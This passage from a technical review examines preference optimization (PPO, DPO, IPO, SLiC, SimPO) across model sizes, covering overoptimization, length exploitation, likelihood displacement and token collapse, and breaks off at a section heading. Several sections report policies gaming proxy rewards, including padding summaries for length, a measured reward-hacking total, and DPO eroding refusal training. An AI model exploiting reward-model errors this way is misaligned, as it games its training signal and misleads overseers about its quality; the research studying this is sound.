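At the lower rate, the 1B policy had a higher win rate than its SFT model. At 2.8B, no setting of the bonus raised the policy's win rate above the SFT model's, even at a twentieth of the learning rate that worked with a KL penalty.

The successful runs did not need the entropy bonus to stay stable. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the 1B policy did about as well when α was zero, so it improved with neither a bonus nor a KL penalty. The bonus shrank during stable runs and grew in those that overoptimized, so a developer who took rising entropy as a sign of healthy variety would have been misled.

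The researchers then reversed the sign of the bonus, so that predictable outputs received a higher reward. This stabilized the 1B policy at the higher learning rate of 10⁻⁶ when α was 0.05 or 0.1. With α at 0.05, its win rate was competitive with the KL-penalized policy's. The reversed bonus did not help at 2.8B, where small values of α stalled learning and larger ones led to overoptimization.

They also measured how much each policy changed from one update to the next. These changes stayed bounded with a KL penalty but kept growing with the entropy bonus, and much tighter clipping did not stop the growth at 2.8B. The total KL distance again did not reliably indicate overoptimization, because the 2.8B policy was severely overoptimized at distances that the 1B and 6.9B policies tolerated.

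### Learning rate and the order of the failures

In these runs without a KL penalty, lowering the learning rate tenfold turned failure into stable training at two of the three sizes, 1B and 6.9B. This may be partly because a policy taking smaller steps changes less over a run of fixed length, which would make a low learning rate another form of early stopping.

This offers another possible explanation for Huang and colleagues' failed runs. They trained every model size at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, three times the rate at which Çağatan and Akgün's KL-penalized policies were stable. That rate suited the larger models but may have been too high for some of the 1B runs. If so, tuning it could have prevented the collapse without a larger model. But the learning rate can't be the whole explanation. Hugging Face's 1B run succeeded at 3 × 10⁻⁶, and Ono and colleagues' 1B policy overoptimized at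 10⁻⁶, with a weaker KL penalty and a reward model trained on limited data.

The order of the failures also doesn't fit a minimum size requirement. If too little capacity had caused them, the 1B policy should have been the hardest to train. Instead, the 2.8B policy was the hardest, and the 6.9B policy behaved much like the 1B one. Çağatan and Akgün ran each setting with only one seed and warn that they can't fully separate this pattern from chance variation between runs. The 2.8B policy failed at all six values of α and at both lower learning rates, so a single unlucky run can't explain this. However, if these runs shared one SFT model and one reward model, a flaw in either could have spoiled them all. The KL-penalized 2.8B policy trained without trouble at 10⁻⁶, so any such flaw did harm only when nothing kept the policy near its reference.

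## Direct preference methods at three sizes: the smallest model drifted furthest and leaned most on length

DPO has no separate reward model, so a small policy trained with it must also learn which outputs people prefer. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO and two similar methods on Reddit summaries, using Pythia models with 1 billion (1B), 2.8B and 6.9B parameters. The 1B policy moved furthest from its reference model and overoptimized almost immediately. Its learned preferences also tracked summary length more closely than the larger policies' preferences did.

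### Three losses for the same pairs

All three methods train on pairs of outputs, and their losses depend on a single quantity, the gap

u = log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ),

with y_w again the preferred output. The gap is zero at the start of training and grows as the policy shifts probability toward the preferred output. At a gap of 10 nats, the odds of the preferred output over the other are about 22,000 times what they were under the reference policy. The losses are

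DPO: −log σ(βu)

IPO: (βu − 1)²

SLiC: max(0, 1 − βu).

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduced identity preference optimization (IPO). Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) comes from earlier work at Google. The table gives the slope of each loss with its sign reversed, so training widens the gap when the number is positive and narrows it when the number is negative.

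| βu | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.18 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −4 | 0 |

DPO keeps widening the gap, though more and more weakly. SLiC stops once u reaches 1/β, but does nothing if updates on other pairs push the gap further. IPO aims for a gap of exactly 1/β and pulls the policy back when it overshoots. With β = 0.1 the target is 10 nats, and with β = 0.5 it is 2. (Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' own version has a target of 1/(2β), so values of β are not directly comparable between the two papers.)

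Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO to fix a weakness in DPO's KL constraint. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an output that always wins must have an infinitely higher reward than the one it beats, because σ(z) approaches 1 only as z goes to infinity. This infinite difference outweighs any finite KL penalty, so the optimal policy never produces the losing output, whatever the value of β.

Real data can have this effect even when people disagree. Suppose 80% of people would prefer one summary to another. If the dataset records only one person's choice, the chosen summary has won 100% of the recorded comparisons. If it records three people's choices, there is still a 51% chance that all three choose the more popular summary.

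Their simplest example has two outputs that are equally likely under the reference policy, one of which always wins. DPO gives the winner all the probability at every β. IPO gives it a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 99% at β = 0.1 but only 62% at β = 1. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives the same reason for preferring IPO, that its preference term is bounded and so can't overwhelm the KL term.

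### The smallest policy had the least control over KL

Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned each Pythia model on human-written summaries. They then trained it with each loss at seven values of β, making one pass through 92,000 human comparisons each time. They used the same learning rate at every size. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset for 256 held-out posts. A win rate near 50% on a sample of this size has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so small differences between runs mean little.

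Across the runs, win rates first rose with KL distance and then fell, and the law that Gao and colleagues had fitted to PPO described the curves well. With all three losses, the 1B policy reached much higher KL distances than the larger policies at the same values of β, had lower win rates, and showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately. The 2.8B and 6.9B policies both did far better, and the 6.9B policy was less prone to overoptimization. With IPO, the 6.9B policy stayed closest to its reference and overoptimized little or not at all.

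DPO and SLiC performed similarly, while IPO generally produced lower KL distances at the same β. IPO still did not fix the 1B policy's problems, even though IPO sets the same target gap for every model size. That target applies only to the outputs in the training pairs, while KL distance is averaged over the policy's own outputs. A small network may drift further because it has to change more of its other behavior to produce the same gap on the training pairs.

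Most runs with a loose KL constraint reached their best win rate after about a quarter of the data, then got worse as the KL distance kept growing. With batches of 128 comparisons, a quarter of the data is about 180 updates, and the learning rate was warming up for the first 150. The early peak and decline appeared at all three sizes, so even the larger policies needed early stopping or a tighter constraint.

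A developer could not have used the usual training statistics to decide when to stop. A DPO policy has an implicit reward, β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ), which researchers can check against human comparisons like any reward model. Among policies of the same size, neither the accuracy of this reward nor the training loss was clearly related to the win rate. With IPO, accuracy and win rate rose together slightly, but only because larger models were better at both. Finding the best checkpoint therefore required judging new summaries from the policy.

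Rafailov and colleagues also saw overoptimization when they used DPO and SLiC to train the newer Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons. The problem is therefore not specific to Pythia or to summarization, but they tested only one size of Gemma, so this experiment doesn't show how size affects overoptimization.

### Measuring how much of the preference was length

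Policies often exploit human preferences by writing longer outputs. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that the preferred summaries in the Reddit data averaged 37.9 tokens and the rejected ones 35.2. A 2.8B Pythia policy trained with DPO learned from this small difference to write summaries about twice as long as either.

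Rafailov and colleagues measured how closely the implicit reward followed length. They sampled summaries from each trained policy for held-out posts and computed the log-ratio log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) for each one. This is the implicit reward without the factor β. They then fitted the line

log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) = γ|y| + error,

where |y| is the number of tokens in the summary and γ is the slope. They repeated this for every model size and checkpoint and compared the values of R², which measures how much of the variation in the log-ratio the line accounts for. If every token added exactly 0.3 nats, R² would be 1 and length alone would determine the implicit reward. If R² were 0.2, most of the variation would come from something else, such as the content of the summary.

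R² was higher for weaker models, with the clearest difference between the 1B policy and the two larger ones. It was also higher at every size when the KL budget was small.

A summary's log-ratio would correlate somewhat with its length even if the policy had learned nothing about length. The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, and on the policy's own outputs each token adds a positive amount on average, so longer summaries tend to have higher log-ratios. This effect should be stronger in policies that have drifted further, so it may have raised R² for the 1B policy. But it can't explain why R² was higher at small KL budgets.

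### Does a tight KL budget favor shortcuts?

Rafailov and colleagues propose one explanation for both patterns. A policy limited by its capacity or its KL budget relies more on simple features of the preferred outputs, such as length. It may then apply those features to outputs unlike any in the data, where they no longer indicate quality.

The formula for the ideal policy π* suggests why the KL budget could have this effect. Suppose a reference policy writes a long summary one time in four and a very accurate one only one time in a hundred, and that both qualities earn the same extra reward. A tight constraint that multiplies the odds of each by 10 would raise long summaries from 25% to 77% but accurate ones only from 1% to 9%, because the reference policy already writes long summaries much more often. With a looser constraint that multiplies the odds by 1,000, accurate summaries would reach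 91%.

For a developer with a small model, loosening the constraint may therefore let the policy drift to where its implicit reward is unreliable, while tightening it may leave length as most of what the policy learns. Yet Park and colleagues found that smaller values of β, which allow more drift, produced longer outputs. Both can be true because a loosely constrained policy can change its length more in absolute terms while changing other things even more, so that length explains a smaller share of the difference.

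One way around the dilemma is to penalize length directly. Park and colleagues subtracted α|y| from the reward and derived the corresponding DPO loss,

−log σ( βu + α|y_w| − α|y_l| ).

When the preferred summary is longer, the length terms account for part of the preference, so the policy has less to learn from that pair. For example, if α is 0.05 and the preferred summary is 20 tokens longer, the terms add 1 to the expression inside σ, and the initial push on the policy falls from 0.50 to 0.27. If the preferred summary is 20 tokens shorter, the push rises to 0.73.

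With this penalty, loosely constrained policies wrote summaries about as short as those of an ordinary DPO policy with β = 0.5. They moved further from the reference model, but their win rate was almost 15% higher. In this experiment, a length penalty with a loose KL constraint worked better than a tight KL constraint alone.

But penalizing length did not stop overoptimization. When Rafailov and colleagues used the same penalty with the 2.8B model, the win rate still fell at high KL distances, and the penalty may have made the decline worse. The policy must have been exploiting something besides length. At low KL distances, the penalized policy did worse than the ordinary one. The experiments also don't show that length caused the 1B policy's poor results, since the researchers tested the penalty only at 2.8B.

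### Why policy size mattered here and not under PPO

In Gao and colleagues' PPO experiments, the smaller and larger policies peaked in quality at almost the same KL distance. The smaller policy drifted further in the same number of steps in both studies, but their results differ on how soon quality starts to fall as the KL distance grows.

The most likely reason is that a DPO policy is also its own reward model, so shrinking the policy shrinks the reward model too. In contrast, the policies Gao and colleagues trained shared a single separate reward model. They had also found that a smaller reward model makes the peak come earlier. If this explanation is right, the 1B policy overoptimized early because it had learned a poor implicit reward, which would fit its greater reliance on length.

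A separate reward model may also limit the policy's drift in a way that DPO does not. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that reward models in practice don't fit the comparisons perfectly, and developers often regularize them further. The rewards therefore stay finite even for an output that won every recorded comparison, so the KL penalty still has some effect.

The DPO runs were also offline. They used a fixed set of summaries, mostly unlike what the policy wrote later in training, whereas PPO scores the policy's latest outputs. Rafailov and colleagues give a theoretical reason why this could matter more when β is small. A language model's scores for possible next tokens can be read as estimates of future reward. Each estimate depends on a weighted combination of the estimates for all the tokens that might follow, including tokens that never appear in the data. A smaller β gives more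 weight to the highest estimate. If ten tokens should have equal estimates but one is too high by 1, that token gets 23% of the weight at β = 1 and over 99.9% at β = 0.1. When β is small, a single error on unfamiliar text can therefore distort the estimate for the preceding token.

In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) give experimental evidence that the source of the pairs matters. They trained T5 models, an older Google family, on the Reddit task. Their original SLiC loss compares the two outputs' raw log-probabilities, not their ratios to a reference policy, and adds a term that keeps the probability of good summaries high.

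When a 770-million-parameter policy was trained directly on human comparisons of other models' summaries, its outputs kept getting longer and never settled at a stable length. Training converged reliably when the pairs were instead sampled from the fine-tuned policy itself and ranked by an 11-billion-parameter model. The ranking model may explain part of the improvement, since the second set of pairs had different labels as well as different summaries.

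The table gives the results for two policy sizes. The win rate is the share of summaries that the 11-billion-parameter ranking model placed above human-written ones.

| Policy | Pairs | Win rate before → after | Words per summary before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million | Human comparisons, best checkpoint | 45.0% → 82.9% | 23.6 → 41.0 |
| 770 million | Policy's own summaries | 45.0% → 86.2% | 23.6 → 38.0 |
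| 11 billion | Policy's own summaries | 62.3% → 96.1% | 24.1 → 36.9 |

These win rates overstate how good the policies are, because the same ranking model also labeled the policies' own summaries for training and selected the best checkpoint in the first row. But human raters also preferred the 770-million-parameter policy's summaries to those of OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter PPO policy 66% of the time. The smaller policy's summaries were slightly longer, and when Zhao and colleagues controlled for length, the two policies did about equally well.

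A policy smaller than Pythia 1B thus gained a great deal from a direct method. Even training on the fixed human comparisons worked well when the researchers stopped it at the right time. Raychev and colleagues' 0.6-billion-parameter story-writing policy also learned from the DPO loss, using fresh outputs and a separate reward model. These results make it unlikely that the DPO loss is unsuitable for policies of about a billion parameters.

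The range of sizes probably explains little of the disagreement with the PPO study, because the smallest policies were similar in size, at 1 and 1.2 billion parameters. The choice of pretrained model could matter more, since Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models rather than Pythia. A direct test would be to train the 1B Pythia policy with DPO on its own summaries, ranked by a 6.9B reward model. If it still overoptimized much earlier than the larger policies, its capacity would be a more likely cause than its implicit reward or the fixed data.

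### A strict DPO stage before online training

Developers sometimes follow DPO with reinforcement learning on the policy's own outputs. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a strict constraint during DPO makes this second stage less safe, even though the policy starts closer to familiar text. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with DPO on general preference data at three values of β. They then trained each version by reinforcement learning on school mathematics questions, with the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward, and checked its answers for accuracy.

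To measure reward hacking, they divided the proxy reward and the accuracy each by its starting value, then subtracted the scaled accuracy from the scaled reward. They then summed the positive differences over the run. The total rose from 31.1 at β = 0.31 to 43.0 at β = 1 and 145.8 at β = 2.38.

Sahoo and colleagues argue that a strict constraint (a high β) makes the policy's outputs less varied, which leaves it in a region where the reward models disagree and their errors are easier to exploit. The reward models did disagree more at higher β, with an average spread of 2.09 at the strictest setting and 1.80 at the loosest. But output entropy, which measures variety, was nearly the same in all three policies, at 0.81 to 0.82. The mathematics in the paper's appendix also implies that a higher β should increase entropy, which contradicts the argument. And the strictest policy's outputs were slightly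 closer to the reward models' training data, not further from it.

The measure of hacking is also fragile. The difference was negative for most of the training, so accuracy had grown more than the proxy reward relative to their starting values. In the run with the lowest β, it fell as low as −3 million. This could happen if the policy's first measured accuracy was zero, because the formula would then divide later accuracies by about one ten-millionth. Any later correct answers would make the difference extremely negative, and the run would count as having almost no hacking at those times.

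The KL penalty in the second stage also increased with β, so the experiment did not vary only the strictness of the DPO stage. With one run at each setting, the three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six. All three values of β are higher than the 0.05 and 0.1 at which Park and colleagues saw the most length exploitation, so we can learn little from the results about loosely constrained policies. The results are weak evidence that a strict DPO stage causes later reward hacking. Because the experiment used only one policy size, it can't show whether a smaller model would be more vulnerable.

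## How a policy is driven onto a few outputs, and where size enters

Policies of about a billion parameters collapsed in some experiments and improved in others, sometimes under nearly the same training. One possible reason is that the formula for the ideal policy multiplies each output's probability under the reference policy by exp(r/β), so a faulty reward does more harm when the starting policy already produces the outputs that exploit it. But the formula doesn't describe how a network learns, and experiments with direct methods show that training can also drive a policy toward outputs that nobody rewarded.

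### One faulty reward and two starting points

In this example, a prompt has three possible outputs. A good one has a proxy reward of 2 and an ordinary one has 0. The third is a glitch, like the run-together summaries of the 1B Pythia policies, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 5. A strong reference policy produces the glitch one time in a million, and a weak one produces it one time in a thousand. These numbers are invented, but the other rows of the table are calculated from them using the formula.

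| Policy | Good | Ordinary | Glitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reference | 30% | 70% | 0.0001% |
| Strong, β = 1 | 76% | 24% | 0.005% |
| Strong, β = 0.5 | 96% | 4% | 0.1% |
| Strong, β = 0.25 | 65% | 0.05% | 35% |
| Weak reference | 10% | 89.9% | 0.1% |
| Weak, β = 1 | 41% | 50% | 8% |
| Weak, β = 0.5 | 19% | 3% | 78% |
| Weak, β = 0.25 | 0.06% | under 0.001% | 99.9% |

At β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the probability of the good output by e^4, or about 55, and that of the glitch by e^10, or about 22,000. For the weak policy, this gives weights of 0.1 × 55 = 5.5 for the good output, 0.9 for the ordinary one and 0.001 × 22,000 = 22 for the glitch. These weights sum to 28.4, so the glitch's new probability is 22/28.4, or 78%. In the strong policy, the glitch is so rare at the start that the same multiplication raises its probability only to about 0.1%.

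The weak policy fails at β = 0.5 but improves at β = 1, where its good outputs rise from 10% to 41%. The strong policy fails too when β is lowered to 0.25, producing the glitch about a third of the time. A developer who trained both policies only at β = 0.5 would see neither result and might conclude that the weak one was too small.

The glitch becomes as common as the good output when

π_ref(glitch) · exp( r(glitch)/β ) = π_ref(good) · exp( r(good)/β ).

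Taking logarithms and solving for β gives the critical value

β = ( r(glitch) − r(good) ) / ln( π_ref(good)/π_ref(glitch) ).

The reward gap is 3, so the critical value of β is 3/ln(300,000), or about 0.24, for the strong reference and 3/ln(100), or about 0.65, for the weak one. When β is below the critical value for a given reference, the glitch is more common than the good output.

On this account, there is no fixed minimum size. A policy that starts weaker needs a larger β or a better reward. The better reward helps more, because a larger β also limits what the policy can learn. Even at its best β, about 0.78, the weak policy produces the good output only 46% of the time, while the strong one can reach 98%. If the reward model scored the glitch 3 instead of 5, the weak policy would produce the good output 81% of the time at β = 0.5.

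Parameter count matters here only through its effect on the reference probabilities, so a small model is at greater risk only if it starts with fewer good outputs or more outputs that the reward model scores too highly.

Reinforcement learning must also sample the glitch before reinforcing it. At their initial rates, the strong policy would produce the glitch about once in a run of a million samples, like those of Huang and colleagues, and the weak policy about a thousand times. The strong policy might therefore finish training at β = 0.25 without ever sampling the glitch, while the weak policy would almost certainly sample it.

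Which training methods work also depends on how far the best outputs are from the policy's usual ones. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) tested this on an artificial task with ten-token outputs and a known reward. Training on old samples instead of fresh ones slowed learning much more when the reward was highest for outputs that the reference policy rarely produced. In language models trained with PPO, fresh samples likewise helped when the goal was the shortest possible output, but made little difference when the goal was an output of average length. A weak starting policy may therefore depend more on fresh samples.

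### Training can make the preferred output less likely

The formula assumes that training can set each output's probability separately. In a network, the same weights produce every output, so an update meant for one changes others. The DPO loss makes this harder to notice because it depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected outputs, which can widen while both become less likely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers for DPO's tendency to push both probabilities toward zero.

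In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of the preferred outputs. The displacement is benign if the probability moves to outputs that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

To test whether displacement requires a complicated task, they trained each policy with DPO on a single prompt. The prompt gave a statement, and the policy had to say in one token whether it agreed. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

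| Policy | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" and its variants, a variant of "No" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "no" |
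| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "sure" |

All three models are large enough to learn a one-token answer to one prompt, so lack of capacity can't explain these results. The largest model had the largest fall, but the models come from different families, so the comparison doesn't establish a trend with size.

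Training a policy to prefer "No" over "Never" can make it more likely to say "Yes", as a simplified example shows. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying a vector for that token with the model's hidden state, a vector that summarizes the text so far. Suppose these vectors were single numbers, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. To raise "No" relative to "Never", training moves the hidden state in the direction (−1) − (−2) = +1. A move of one unit changes the score of "Never" by −2, of "No" by −1 and of "Yes" by +1. If the policy started with 85% "No", 5% "Never" and 10% "Yes", it would end with 53%, 1% and 46%. The loss goes down because "No" is now 46 times as likely as "Never" instead of 17 times, even though "No" has become less likely and "Yes" more likely.

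This example leaves out changes to the token vectors themselves, which the full analysis includes. For longer outputs, the analysis leads to a measure of similarity,

CHES = ⟨H₊, H₋⟩ − ‖H₊‖²,

where H₊ is the sum of the hidden states over the preferred output's tokens, H₋ is the same sum for the rejected output, and ⟨H₊, H₋⟩ is their inner product. Razin and colleagues trained the same three models on groups of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. The higher the score, the more the preferred outputs lost probability. When the score was low, they gained. Counting how many characters differed between the two outputs did not predict the effect.

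Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often, training on pairs of the models' own outputs. For over 70% of the requests, both outputs were refusals. But the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B. Training on fresh outputs from the policy therefore doesn't prevent this problem, and may cause it if the outputs are too alike. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rates.

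*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still lists limited capacity among the proposed causes of displacement, along with similar pairs and the initial SFT model. The one-token experiments show only that displacement can happen without a capacity limit. A small policy might still show more displacement than a large one on a large dataset if it represents different outputs more similarly, but none of these experiments tested that.

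### Pushing down an unlikely output

Displacement doesn't explain why a policy would concentrate on a few outputs. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trace this to the softmax function, which turns token scores z into probabilities p_i = exp(z_i)/Σ exp(z_j). They analyze a simple classifier in which training pushes one token, y, down. With a step of size s, the scores change by

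−s(1 − p_y) for the token y, and

+s·p_i for every other token i.

The most likely token gets the largest boost. The table shows how one step with s = 2 affects four tokens, first when training pushes down the least likely token and then when it pushes down the most likely one.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 75% | 29% |
| B | 30% | 21% | 59% |
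| C | 9% | 4% | 12% |
| D | 1% | 0.05% | 1% |

Pushing D down lowers its probability by less than one percentage point, but A gains 15 points, mostly from B and C. B loses almost a third of its probability even though training never pushed it down, and B could be the start of a good output. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Pushing A down instead makes the distribution more even.

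The squeezing effect is another reason fixed pairs can be harmful. The rejected output in such a pair often comes from another model or a person, so it may have very low probability under the policy. Training on the policy's own samples usually pushes down outputs that were more likely to begin with. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO also push outputs down, but these are outputs the policy recently sampled.

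The calculation leaves out the push on the preferred output, which happens at the same time and can cancel the effect when both outputs follow the same text. Ren and Sutherland therefore checked the prediction on Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion, using 5,000 comparisons from each of two datasets. During DPO, nearly all the outputs they tracked became less likely, including rephrasings of the preferred one. The tokens that the policy ranked first became much more likely, and their total log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may be why some policies repeat phrases after preference optimization.

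The curves in the DPO comparison across sizes had similar shapes for all four models, from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, so there was no sign of a threshold in that range. It is unclear from the theory whether squeezing should be worse for small policies. A small policy may assign less probability to text written by stronger models, which would make squeezing worse. But squeezing is also worse when a policy is already very confident in its first choice, and that may be more common in large models.

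More supervised fine-tuning on preferred outputs made the effect stronger, because it made the policy more confident before DPO began. Ren and Sutherland reduced the effect by also fine-tuning on the rejected outputs, which made those outputs less unlikely. The policy was slightly worse at first. After four passes of DPO, however, its outputs beat those of a normally trained policy in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

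### Collapse onto a token the model almost never used

Squeezing strengthens what a policy already favors, so it can't explain why a policy would repeat a token it almost never used before. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of collapse in *ECHO* by training Llama 2 7B to rank 5,383 lists of four driving decisions by how serious the consequences would be. The loss compared the outputs' average log-probability per token, without a reference policy. After 504 steps, the policy picked the best decision in 99.5% of unseen lists. But when it generated text, 96% of its samples were degenerate, and almost all of those repeated "textt", a fragment from the far end of its vocabulary.

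The collapse was caused by what Li and colleagues call the common-mode offset, a shift in the hidden states that was nearly the same at every position, for every prompt, and for both preferred and rejected outputs. In four collapsing runs, the offset alone lowered the scores of both kinds of output by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the difference between them by less than 3. A loss that depends only on this difference therefore does little to stop the offset from growing. The offset also raises the score of the token whose vector is closest to it in direction. Once that token outscores the base model's usual first choice, it can dominate the text.

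Li and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the offset directly. Adding it to an untrained copy of the base model caused the same collapse, while random shifts of the same size did not. Subtracting half of the offset's effect on the collapsed policy's token scores reduced the share of degenerate samples from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts.

In the three-output example, the glitch wins because it has a high reward. Here, the token that takes over typically starts 17 to 39 nats below the base model's first choice, so by the formula it would need a reward at least 8.5 higher to catch up at β = 0.5. But nobody rewarded "textt". The loss scores only the outputs in the dataset, so it does not directly penalize the policy for repeating "textt" in its own outputs.

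The researchers repeated the training on 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Fourteen collapsed within six times the original number of steps. The table shows the shortest training run in which each model collapsed, as a multiple of 504 steps, for families with more than one size.

| Family | Result, from smallest to largest |
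|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B: 6×; 7B and 14B: 3× |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B: 1×; 3B: no collapse by 6×; 8B: 1× |
| Gemma 2 | 2B: no collapse by 3×; 9B: 1× |

This was not a controlled test of policy size. The three smallest Qwen models were run only at 1× and 6×, so they might also have collapsed by 3×. The 1B Llama model was instruction-tuned, and nearly all the models had only one run. Still, if small policies were especially prone to this failure, they should have collapsed first, and in the Qwen and Gemma families they did not.

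The choice of loss mattered far more. The gradient of a ranking loss like DPO's is almost zero once the scaled difference between two outputs reaches 5. If the loss multiplies the average log-probability per token by 0.12, as here, reaching that point takes a difference of 5/0.12, or about 42 nats per token. Ordinary DPO sums the log-ratios over all tokens, so with β = 0.1 and outputs that average 182 tokens, it takes only 5/(0.1 × 182), or about 0.3 nats per token. The table compares losses for Llama 2 7B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. A public reward model chose between the trained policy's samples and the base model's.

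| Loss | Difference needed (nats per token) | Degenerate samples | Win rate over base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 42 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference policy | 42 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO | 2.4 | 0.7% | 7% |
| DPO | 0.3 | 3% | 68% |

Adding a reference policy did not prevent the collapse, so DPO's advantage comes from requiring a much smaller difference. SimPO's samples rarely repeated themselves but were often strings of unrelated words. SimPO also collapsed when all the weights were trained for three times as many steps, with 80% of samples degenerate. DPO trained for three times as long with LoRA did not collapse.

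The starting policy also mattered. Li and colleagues trained a supervised fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with SimPO, and its samples beat the starting policy's 63% of the time. After three times as many steps, they won only 34% of the time, although the policy had not collapsed onto one token.

### Loss functions for policies with limited capacity

If a policy can't separate two outputs as far as a loss requires, another loss might work better. Mohri and Zhong (2026) analyze this case mathematically in *Mind the Gap*. They define capacity as K, the largest difference in score that a model can produce between two outputs. K differs from parameter count, and a large network has a small K if its outputs or its fine-tuning are restricted.

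They ask whether minimizing a loss also minimizes ranking mistakes, a property called consistency. They prove that ordinary losses such as DPO's can't guarantee this for networks, because the two outputs in some pairs are so alike that the network can hardly score them differently. The loss is then almost the same whether or not the ranking is right. Requiring the preferred output to win by a margin γ restores a guarantee, but a model can't satisfy a margin larger than K.

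For a loss Φ that depends on the score difference, they measure the cost of such a margin by the ratio

ρ = Φ(K − γ)/Φ(−γ).

With K = 2 and γ = 4, the ratio is about 0.53 for DPO's logistic loss with β = 1. It is 0.36 for the squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z)², and 0.22 for the cubic version, where z is the score difference minus the margin. A smaller ratio means a stronger guarantee. But a model that ranks every pair correctly by the full K makes no mistakes under any of these losses, even though the logistic loss guarantees only that at most 53% of its rankings are wrong. The theory thus compares the losses' guarantees, which may differ from how well the trained models do.

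Mohri and Zhong tested the prediction by training Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's comparisons with a margin of 1. They restricted capacity with rank-8 LoRA, which limits how many independent changes training can make to each weight matrix. Over five runs, ranking accuracy averaged 71.6% with DPO's loss, 94.5% with IPO's squared loss and 99.7% with the cubic hinge.

The experiment varied the loss but kept capacity fixed. The same restricted model reached 99.7% accuracy with the cubic hinge, so it evidently had enough capacity to rank the pairs. DPO's lower score must have had another cause, such as weaker updates on pairs that missed the margin. The 99.7% is also far higher than human agreement on such comparisons would normally allow, so it probably comes from pairs the model had trained on. Mohri and Zhong's other experiments used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which are too similar in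 size to show how a much smaller policy would respond.

Better ranking also doesn't ensure better text. Across 17 of Li and colleagues' runs on UltraFeedback, the policies that ranked unseen pairs more accurately tended to produce samples that a public reward model scored lower (rank correlation −0.78).

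## Small models that gained, stayed level or got worse

Tests of models down to about half a billion parameters show no minimum size below which preference optimization fails whatever the starting point, data and settings. In one comparison, a model of that size gained more from DPO than one 14 times larger. In another, a 4-billion-parameter model improved at mathematics but got worse at programming under the same training method. The mechanisms that narrow a policy to a few outputs also don't start at any particular parameter count.

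### The smallest InstructGPT model

Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues trained from GPT-3, to untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. Preference optimization was only part of the reason, because the smaller model had already been fine-tuned on human-written answers (SFT). It also learned from a reward model larger than itself.

Labelers' ratings rose when the researchers gave GPT-3 a well-chosen prompt with examples, rose again with SFT, and rose further with PPO. Ouyang and colleagues show how much each step added at 1.3 billion parameters only in a chart, but they give figures for the largest model. After PPO, the largest model beat untuned GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons and the SFT model in 73.4%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those win rates correspond to reward gaps of about 1.7 and 1.0, so PPO contributed roughly three fifths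 of the total gain. The split may have been different for the smallest model.

The 1.3-billion-parameter model's poor result on TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods, seems to come from the pretraining text that the researchers mixed in, which protected the model's other skills. Untuned GPT-3 of that size gave true answers to 31.2% of the questions. The figure was 54.6% after PPO alone and 29.7% after PPO with pretraining text.

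### DPO below one billion parameters

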